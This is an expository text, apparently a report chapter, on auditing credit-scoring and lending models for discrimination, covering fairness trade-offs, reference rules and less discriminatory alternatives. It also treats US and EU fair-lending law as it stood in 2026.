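An auditor usually cannot find a rule that is calibrated within each group and also makes mistakes at equal rates in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that if groups default at different rates, a calibrated score generally cannot also be balanced. A balanced score gives people who repay the same average predicted risk in every group, and does the same for people who default.

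The proof needs only a little algebra. Let p be a group's default rate, x the average predicted risk of those who repay, and y the average predicted risk of those who default. In a calibrated score, the group's average predicted risk equals its default rate:

p = (1 − p) × x + p × y

Rearranging gives:

p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right side is the same, so p has to be the same too. The two exceptions are when the groups have equal default rates and when the score predicts perfectly. With perfect prediction, x is 0 and y is 1, and the original equation holds for any default rate.

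Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, a calibrated score assigns each person a risk of either 5% or 25%, and the lender approves everyone at 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 5% risk, approved | 800 | 400 |
| People at 25% risk, denied | 200 | 600 |
| Overall default rate | 9% | 17% |
| Share of repayers denied | 150 of 910 (16%) | 450 of 830 (54%) |
| Share of defaulters approved | 40 of 90 (44%) | 20 of 170 (12%) |

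The lender uses one accurate score and one cut-off, yet it denies more than half of the people in group B who would have repaid. To bring that share down to group A's 16%, it would have to approve about 418 of the 600 higher-risk people in group B while still denying all 200 higher-risk people in group A. With a finer score, a lender could by chance equalise both error rates at a single cut-off, but then either the people it approved or the people it denied would default at different rates in the two groups.

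Real credit scores are neither calibrated nor balanced. Bakker and colleagues found that Black people fell delinquent more often than white people with the same score, which suggests that scores favour Black borrowers. But among people with no serious delinquency in the following four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than white people's, which suggests that scores disadvantage Black borrowers. Even among those with no late payment between 1997 and 2020, Black people's scores in 2012 were about 13 points lower. They conclude that only equal repayment rates would remove both biases.

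Mortgage decisions produce similar contradictions. Elzayn and colleagues applied six definitions of fairness to the US market. Among applicants who repaid, lenders had denied Black applicants more often than white ones, but among those who defaulted, the two groups were about equally likely to have had every application approved. The researchers also worked out that a lender that judged applicants only on their risk would generally satisfy just one of the six definitions, which requires marginal borrowers in every group to default equally often.

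So the result of one of these tests is not enough to establish whether a lender is fair. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), discussing a similar conflict over a criminal-justice score, endorses the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that people must choose between such standards on moral grounds.

### Is predicted risk a just standard?

One argument for using predicted risk is that a loan a borrower can't repay damages her credit and may make her lose her home, so approving more high-risk applicants to equalise error rates could harm the group it was meant to help. A single standard of risk also treats applicants with the same prospects of repaying alike. Jung and colleagues consider unequal error rates a poor measure of discrimination because, even under a single standard, the rates depend on how many people in each group are near the cut-off.

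Supporters of credit scores can also point to what scores replaced. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, recount that in the 1950s and 1960s loan officers relied on their own judgement, and some lenders required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. They find it credible that scoring extends more credit to minority applicants than other methods do, as lenders claim. The Federal Reserve studied scores using a database it built in 2007. It acknowledged that scores had a "differential effect" on racial groups, but concluded that credit characteristics did not act as proxies for race. Kumar and colleagues think the definition of a proxy used to reach that conclusion has limitations.

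Critics reply that even an accurate prediction can prolong past injustice. The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report by a coalition of US civil rights groups, argues that AI systems perpetuate and amplify discrimination, in part because of biased training data. Credit files offer a plausible mechanism. A person whom lenders reject has less chance to build a credit record, so her file is thinner and her score less reliable the next time she applies. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". In that case, the reference rule helps create the thin files that seem to justify its rejections.

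The best evidence on where the differences begin partly supports each side. Bakker and colleagues report that by age 25, more than 69% of Black adults have a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 31% of white adults. Most of these delinquencies involve credit cards, student loans and unpaid bills, and the researchers think worse loan terms probably don't explain them. This weakens the argument that lenders' treatment of borrowers produced the gap.

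But Bakker and colleagues also studied children whose families moved between counties. Children who spent longer in a place where people repaid their debts were more likely to repay their own as adults, even compared with people on the same income. The results suggest that the racial gap would largely disappear if Black and white children grew up in counties with no such gap. Nobody chooses where to grow up, so this gives critics a strong reason to doubt that people deserve their scores.

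People can accept these findings and still disagree about who should bear the cost. If the lender bears it, some of its loans will lose money or other borrowers will pay more. If the applicant bears it, she is disadvantaged by a childhood she didn't choose. Public programmes could spread the cost more widely, but a lender cannot set those up. The predicted-risk standard is the stronger basis for judging whether a lender treated its applicants consistently with its business, but a weak basis for calling the resulting distribution of credit just, particularly where the lender's own denials keep credit files thin.

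An auditor can inform this argument without settling it, by removing the disputed input from the rule and reporting how the approval gap and the accuracy of the predictions change. If dropping credit-history length barely reduces accuracy and narrows the gap by several points, few people will defend using it. If accuracy falls a great deal, the two sides at least know that they disagree about whether the extra accuracy justifies the wider gap.

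### Reporting results under several rules

When reasonable people favour different rules, the auditor can test the decisions against each one. Before seeing any results, the auditor should publish the rules, the reasons for including each one and the planned comparisons. Otherwise readers cannot know whether the auditor tried ten rules and reported only the three that gave the most striking results.

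For the invented lender, the auditor might use the original rule, the version that also requires savings, and the alternative rule.

| Reference rule | Rule's approval gap | Gap the model adds | Denied among those the rule approves, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7 points | 13.3 points | 10% and 25% |
| With savings | 22 points | 8 points | 6% and 11% |
| Alternative | 33.3 points | −3.3 points | 11% and 25% |

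Under every rule, the model denied a larger share of qualified applicants in group B than in group A. The difference ranges from 4.5 to 15 points, and under the rule that requires savings it could be due to chance. The direction of the model's effect on the total gap depends on the rule, so the auditor should report that the effect ranged from narrowing the gap by 3.3 points to widening it by 13.3. Two of the three rules show widening, but the auditor should not decide the direction by majority, because adding another rule could change the count.

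The range shows how much the answer depends on the choice of rule. It is not a confidence interval, and it gives no probability that the truth lies inside it. Each figure in the range still needs its own margin of error.

Elzayn and colleagues, for example, estimated the gap in mortgage denial rates between Black and white applicants using several sets of controls. The smallest set included income, loan amount and loan purpose. Larger sets added credit scores, debts and the government software's recommendation, and one also added the county. They also varied the statistical method. The largest estimate was more than six times the smallest, but every estimate showed a higher denial rate for Black applicants. The direction of the gap is therefore well established across these specifications, but its size is not. The researchers point out that the smallest estimates may be the most accurate,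 or may come from controls that hide discrimination.

The same approach works for comparisons between places. California had smaller violations than Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska and Oklahoma on all six measures that Elzayn and colleagues used to rank the states, so a person could conclude that California's market was fairer than theirs without deciding which measure was best. For many other pairs of states, the answer depended on the measure.

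### Could a lender choose a convenient rule?

One objection is that a lender will propose whichever rule makes its model look best. Such a lender would want the alternative rule, because it turns a 13.3-point problem into a 3.3-point improvement. Publishing the rule beforehand offers little protection, because the lender already has its model's decisions. It can test many rules in private, then announce the most favorable one as though it had not seen the results.

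Testing several rules helps because a lender that argues for its preferred rule cannot remove the findings under the others. But each added rule can only shorten the list of conclusions that hold under all of them, so a lender that proposes enough odd rules could leave the auditor with no definite conclusion. An advocate who wanted to condemn the lender could also widen the range of findings by proposing rules that make the lender look worse.

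The auditor therefore needs a standard for admitting rules, and repayment records can provide part of it. The two rules disagree mainly about 60 people in group A, whom only the alternative rule approves, and 60 in group B, whom only the original rule approves. The model approved loans for 50 of the first set and 38 of the second. Suppose five of the 50 borrowers in group A defaulted (10%), and four of the 38 in group B (10.5%). With default rates this close, the records don't support accepting these people in group A while rejecting those in group B, as the alternative rule does.

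A large difference would have been a good argument for the lender's rule. With so few loans, though, the auditor should be careful about excluding the rule. The true default rate for people like the 38 borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 24%, and the model may have picked the safest of the 60. An auditor who cannot exclude the rule should keep it in the table, label it as the lender's proposal and show this comparison beside it.

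Someone other than the lender also has to make the final choice of rule. Kumar and colleagues report that when the CFPB gave Upstart its assurance in 2017, advocacy groups complained that the Bureau had not tried to replicate the company's fair lending analysis. Publishing the rules and the code would let others repeat such a comparison, if they could also get the data. Black and colleagues argue that supervisors play a unique role in making lenders' fairness programmes work, and note that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination include almost nothing similar. A supervisor can reject a lender's rule and demand another comparison, but a consultant paid by the lender may have to accept the rule or lose the client.

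## What does the law ask the comparison to show?

Courts must decide lending discrimination claims even though people disagree about what makes lending just. US law divides a claim into steps and assigns the burden of proving each step to one side. A comparison with a reference rule can supply evidence at several steps, but it rarely proves a whole claim. Several federal regulators have also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, so the same audit finding may matter in one forum but not in another.

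### Disparate treatment and the examiners' benchmark

Few lenders admit to discriminating, so most disparate treatment claims rest on comparisons. Courts commonly use an order of proof from employment law. The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she qualified for the loan, and that the lender turned her down while lending to similar people outside the group. The lender must then give a legitimate reason for the denial. If it does, she has to show that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

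If the lender denied an applicant whom the reference rule would have approved, the denial helps her at the first step as evidence that she qualified by a standard anyone can read. It helps her less at the last step, because the lender can reply that its model considers facts the rule leaves out, and she then needs evidence that this reply is untrue.

Bank examiners look for such evidence with the interagency manual's benchmark method, which compares the strongest denied applicant from the protected group with the weakest approved applicants from the comparison group. Suppose a bank limits the debt-to-income ratio to 43% but lets its underwriters make exceptions. The bank denied three Black applicants for excessive debt, with ratios of 44%, 46% and 49%. The applicant at 44% is the benchmark.

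The bank also approved three white applicants with debt ratios of 45%, 46% and 48%, all higher than the benchmark applicant's. The bank justifies the first approval by the applicant's savings, which would cover a year's payments, and the second by an excellent credit score. The examiner checks that the benchmark applicant had neither. The bank cannot explain the third approval, and that borrower had a higher ratio than two of the Black applicants it denied. The examiner now has evidence of unequal treatment tied to named applicants and their files, which a regression cannot provide.

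However, the method picks out extreme cases. When underwriters use discretion, they will deny some strong applicants and approve some weak ones, even if race plays no part. An auditor should therefore also look for denied white applicants who were stronger than approved Black ones. If this reverse comparison finds just as many cases, the bank's underwriters are inconsistent but not necessarily biased.

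The method also needs adapting for an automated lender, because a model that weighs dozens of facts will often have good reason to approve someone with a ratio of 48% and deny someone at 44%. A reference rule can rank applications as a whole instead of by a single ratio. The invented lender with 1,000 applicants denied 50 people in group B whom the rule approved, and approved 60 people in group A whom the rule denied. That makes 50 × 60 = 3,000 pairs in which the person from B did better under the rule but the person from A got the loan. There are 40 × 10 = 400 pairs in the other direction.

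Software that ignores race can still produce an imbalance this striking through its other inputs, so the imbalance does not prove disparate treatment. The auditor can use the pairs to decide which files to read first.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate impact claims do not require proof of intent. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had a test for them in its Fair Housing Act regulations since 2013, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) recounts. The test has three steps:

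1. The claimant proves that a practice has a discriminatory effect.
2. The lender proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The claimant can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

At the first step, the claimant must show more than a gap in approval rates. In its 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required the claimant to identify the policy that causes the disparity. Comparing the lender's decisions with a rule can help isolate a policy's effect. The invented lender's model added 13.3 points to the approval gap that the original rule would have produced. Those points are the relevant effect if the claimant challenges the lender's choice of model over that rule, but not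 if she challenges the use of credit scores, which the rule also uses.

The second step depends on what counts as a good reason. A federal district court in Illinois held in *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank* (1997) that a lender must show a "manifest relationship" between the practice and the applicant's creditworthiness. Other decisions are similar, and they are the basis for the view that creditworthiness is the only accepted justification. But until 2026, the federal commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act used the broader phrase "legitimate business need".

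Which reference an auditor should use depends on the reading. Suppose a lender denies people who are likely to repay early. On the narrow reading, its defence fails, and the right comparison is a reference that predicts default. On the broad reading, the lender may have a defence, and the auditor needs a reference that predicts profit.

### When does a simple rule count as an alternative?

A reference rule can weaken a lender's case most at the third step. If a simple rule performs about as well as the deployed model and has a smaller gap, it is a candidate for a less discriminatory alternative.

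Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the auditor tests three ways of choosing 1,200 of them. The lender earns $400 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. Assume the lender once approved everyone in a trial, so the auditor knows who would have repaid.

| | Deployed model | Simple rule | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rating a defaulter as riskier than a repayer | 73% | 72.5% | 68% |
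| Approved in group A | 700 | 660 | 620 |
| Approved in group B | 500 | 540 | 580 |
| Approval gap (points) | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Defaults among 1,200 loans | 72 | 74 | 90 |
| Profit | $163,200 | $154,400 | $84,000 |

The third model has the smallest gap but cuts profit by almost half, so it does not serve the lender's interest comparably well. The simple rule is harder to judge because it reduces the gap by 8 points and loses only half a point of accuracy, but lowers profit by 5%. A lender could call it nearly as good or clearly worse, depending on whether it reported accuracy or profit.

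The difference in profit may also be due to chance, since it comes from two extra defaults. Suppose the model and the rule both approve the same 1,050 people, and each approves another 150 whom the other denies. If about 20 people in each set of 150 default, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about six defaults. The auditor therefore has no good evidence that the rule is worse.

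The auditor also lacks good evidence that the reference rule is as good as the model. The results are consistent with the rule causing 14 more defaults than the model, which would cost about $62,000. When the evidence is this weak, the side with the burden of proof loses, and under HUD's test that side is the claimant.

The Upstart monitorship ended in 2024 at an impasse. An alternative model offered a smaller disparity, but the company and its monitor, Relman Colfax, could not agree on how much accuracy, if any, a lender must give up for such a reduction. No regulator had set a figure, and the monitor had no power to impose one.

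A strict standard of equal accuracy would make the third step nearly useless, because lenders usually choose the model that scored highest in testing, even if only by luck, while a loose one would require lenders to accept real losses. The most defensible rule would bar a lender from rejecting an alternative over a difference too small to distinguish from noise, provided the test was large enough to detect a loss that matters.

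### Searching for alternatives

An auditor's reference rule might happen to be a good alternative, but a deliberate search is more likely to find one. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, treat the search as a problem of optimisation. In simplified form, the auditor looks for the linear model that solves:

minimise |e(A) − e(B)|, subject to e ≤ e₀ and f ≤ f₀

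Here e(A) and e(B) are the shares of good borrowers in groups A and B whom the model denies, e is that share across both groups, and f is the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. The limits e₀ and f₀ express the lender's business needs, and an auditor could set them at the deployed model's error rates.

The search either finds a model with a smaller disparity, which a claimant can present in court, or certifies that no such model exists, which helps the lender. The certificate covers only linear models with the same inputs, tested on the same data, so a more flexible model or an additional variable might still reduce the disparity.

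An alternative that looks better on old data can fail to help new applicants. Suppose a model denied someone in group B who would have repaid. An auditor could add an exception that approves anyone with exactly her file. The new model would be more accurate on the old data and have a smaller gap, but the exception would do nothing for next year's applicants. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows formally that alternatives almost always exist in retrospect for a fixed population, but that it is much harder to establish how a model will perform on people not yet observed. An auditor should therefore choose the alternative on one set of applications and test it on another.

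They also proved that finding a less discriminatory model at a given level of performance is computationally hard in the worst case. But they found that approximate searches work well in practice and take little compute, so the worst-case result gives lenders only a limited excuse for not looking for a better model, even if they can't find the best one.

An alternative can also satisfy the lender and shrink the gap without helping anyone. In the example, a lender could reduce the gap from 20 points to 12 by approving 620 people in group A instead of 700, and the same 500 in group B. Eighty people would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain one. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), a later version of the work, concludes that no purely numerical definition is sufficient and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. For an auditor, this means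 reporting how many people in each group gain and lose loans under the alternative, as well as the change in the gap.

### How lenders search in practice

Supervision is confidential, so it has been hard to learn whether lenders carry out such searches. The 35 interviews that Black and colleagues published in 2026 provide the best account. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a unit responsible for compliance. Lenders typically begin by sorting models by risk, and they look most closely at the models that approve or price loans.

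Staff review each input to guard against disparate treatment. A former regulator described lists in three colours: red variables are forbidden, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear connection with credit. Many lenders look for disparate impact by computing adverse impact ratios and standardised mean differences. One lawyer's institution instead compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates. If the model did not make the differences between groups worse, the institution considered the risk low. That check resembles calibration and may support a business justification, but it leaves out the third step, because a model can reproduce historical differences even when a less discriminatory model is available.

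Most interviewees said they mainly looked for alternatives by removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. Several considered this obsolete for machine learning, and FinRegLab's research with Stanford suggests they were right, since removing influential variables hardly made models fairer. A few lenders went much further, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the best.

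The simple rule in the example would pass that test on accuracy, since half a point is 0.7% of 73, but it would fail at many lenders. Some tolerated no loss at all, and a vendor recalled modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in a common accuracy measure was meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decay by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. If a lender accepts that much decay for its own convenience, it is hard to see why it should reject a smaller loss that would reduce a disparity.

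Fear of disparate treatment claims also limits the search. Many lenders withhold data on race and sex from the people who build models, and some withhold the test results too. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another institution gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limited how often they could run it to keep them from working out the demographic data from repeated results.

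Lenders usually record the outcome in a memo for regulators, which lists the model's variables and performance, the disparities, any alternatives, and the reasons for rejecting them. An auditor should ask for this memo early. A lender is in a strong position if it tested a thousand alternatives and can explain its choice, but not if it removed a few variables and stopped. A lender that stopped there will have difficulty justifying its model if a simple rule is fairer and performs almost as well. One lawyer's institution often did not test conventional models, because it was confident that it could justify them as common practice.

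The interviews don't show how common each practice is. The sample was not representative and included nobody from a smaller institution or a state regulator, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to take part. Black and colleagues conducted the interviews before the main federal changes took effect. Interviewees said that lenders did most of the work because of examinations, so lenders may now be doing less of it.

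### Federal credit law after July 2026

The most important of those changes concerns Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation, which since July 21, 2026 has stated that the Act does not provide for such a test.

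The Bureau argues from the text of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits and does not mention effects. It acknowledges that Senate and House reports from the 1970s support disparate impact, but gives the text more weight. NCLC replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact, and has left 50 years of consistent interpretation in place. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that lower courts have consistently found that it does.

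A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, but has to persuade the court to reject the Bureau's interpretation. This is easier now that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The borrower can still use an audit finding as evidence, but may lose on the law before anyone examines it.

The Bureau itself is unlikely to act on the finding. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. At most, a comparison with a reference rule could help an investigator decide where to look for such evidence, since it is not direct evidence itself.

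The new regulation still allows proxy claims, but only if the lender designed or applied the neutral criterion intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. The statistical tests for proxies cannot establish that intent. If an auditor shows that applicants' colleges predict race and add almost nothing to the prediction of default, the claimant would still need evidence of why the lender chose the variable, such as an email or a design document.

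Ignoring the auditor's warning might not prove intent either. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. A lender that keeps the variable for a trivial gain in accuracy invites suspicion, but it can argue that it acted in spite of the effect.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the regulation. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the District of Columbia, arguing among other things that the Bureau exceeded its authority and failed to answer public comments properly. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among its lawyers. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed in federal district court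 in Boston on October 29. NCLC represents these plaintiffs, so its account of the law comes from a participant in the litigation. If either suit succeeds, the old commentary could return, including the Bureau's own statement of the three-step logic.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many nonbank lenders, followed the Bureau in August 2026. Under its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency will no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context. The FTC also agreed to relax obligations in three earlier settlements with car dealers and a person connected with one of them. It will still pursue disparate treatment, including cases in which a neutral policy conceals discriminatory intent. An audit finding could prompt such a case but could not prove it on its own.

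The Commission objects to the statistics as well as the legal theory. It calls BISG, the method that infers race from surname and address, "dodgy", and lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies". BISG does mislabel many people, but its errors usually shrink a measured gap, so they are no reason to assume the gap is false. An auditor who expects a hostile reader should use reported race wherever it exists.

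The Commission argues more broadly that fear of disparate impact claims forces businesses to balance their decisions by race. The interviews with lenders provide little evidence that this happens now. Lenders kept racial data away from their modellers and often refused to give up any accuracy to narrow a gap between groups. These findings do not answer the constitutional objection, which also concerns what the law encourages.

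### Mortgages and the states

Disparate impact claims are more secure in mortgage lending, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision binds lower courts whatever the agencies do. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and other loans secured by one. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations and leave the standards to the courts. A supplemental notice later that year still described this as a proposal. Repeal would remove the written three-step test, but plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims. A comparison with mortgage underwriting software or a published fee table would remain useful evidence, though the parties might have to argue about who must prove what.

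Whether anyone will act on an audit of other loans increasingly depends on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. Massachusetts, for example, reached a settlement with Earnest over the lender's use of colleges' default rates. The settlement helps show what a state will investigate, but it is less useful for determining what an auditor must prove, because no court tested the evidence.

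Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reported in September that California legislators had passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing. If the bill takes effect, auditors will have another public body to approach with findings that federal agencies would decline to pursue.

New Jersey has gone further by changing the order of proof. Its civil rights agency adopted a disparate impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on September 3, 2026. According to the complaint, as described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), a claimant can rely on national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically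 significant. In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

That last change would reverse the result in the worked example. With only two defaults separating the simple rule from the deployed model, neither side could prove much about which performs better. Under HUD's test, the lender would win at the third step because the claimant could not show that the simple rule serves the lender's interest. Under New Jersey's test, as the association describes it, the lender would lose unless it could show that the simple rule is worse. The lender would then have a strong incentive to search for alternatives before anyone sued, and to run trials large enough to compare them.

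The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids, and that it violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This is an opponent's description of the rule, and no judge had ruled on the claims when Romero wrote. Even if the provision on outside statistics survives, it would be a poor guide for auditors. Census figures describe everyone in an area, including people who never applied, so they cannot show how a lender's model treated its applicants.

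### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates credit-scoring systems before anyone brings a claim. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it records events automatically and a person can oversee it. Many lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to December 2, 2027.

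The Act sets no adverse impact ratio and no limit on how much fairness a lender may give up to preserve accuracy. A comparison with a reference rule could therefore show that a provider overlooked a bias it should have examined, but whether the disparity is unlawful depends on separate European and national discrimination law. The logs and documentation the Act requires are of more practical use to auditors, because they would make it much easier to replay past decisions and confirm that the model under audit is the one the lender used.
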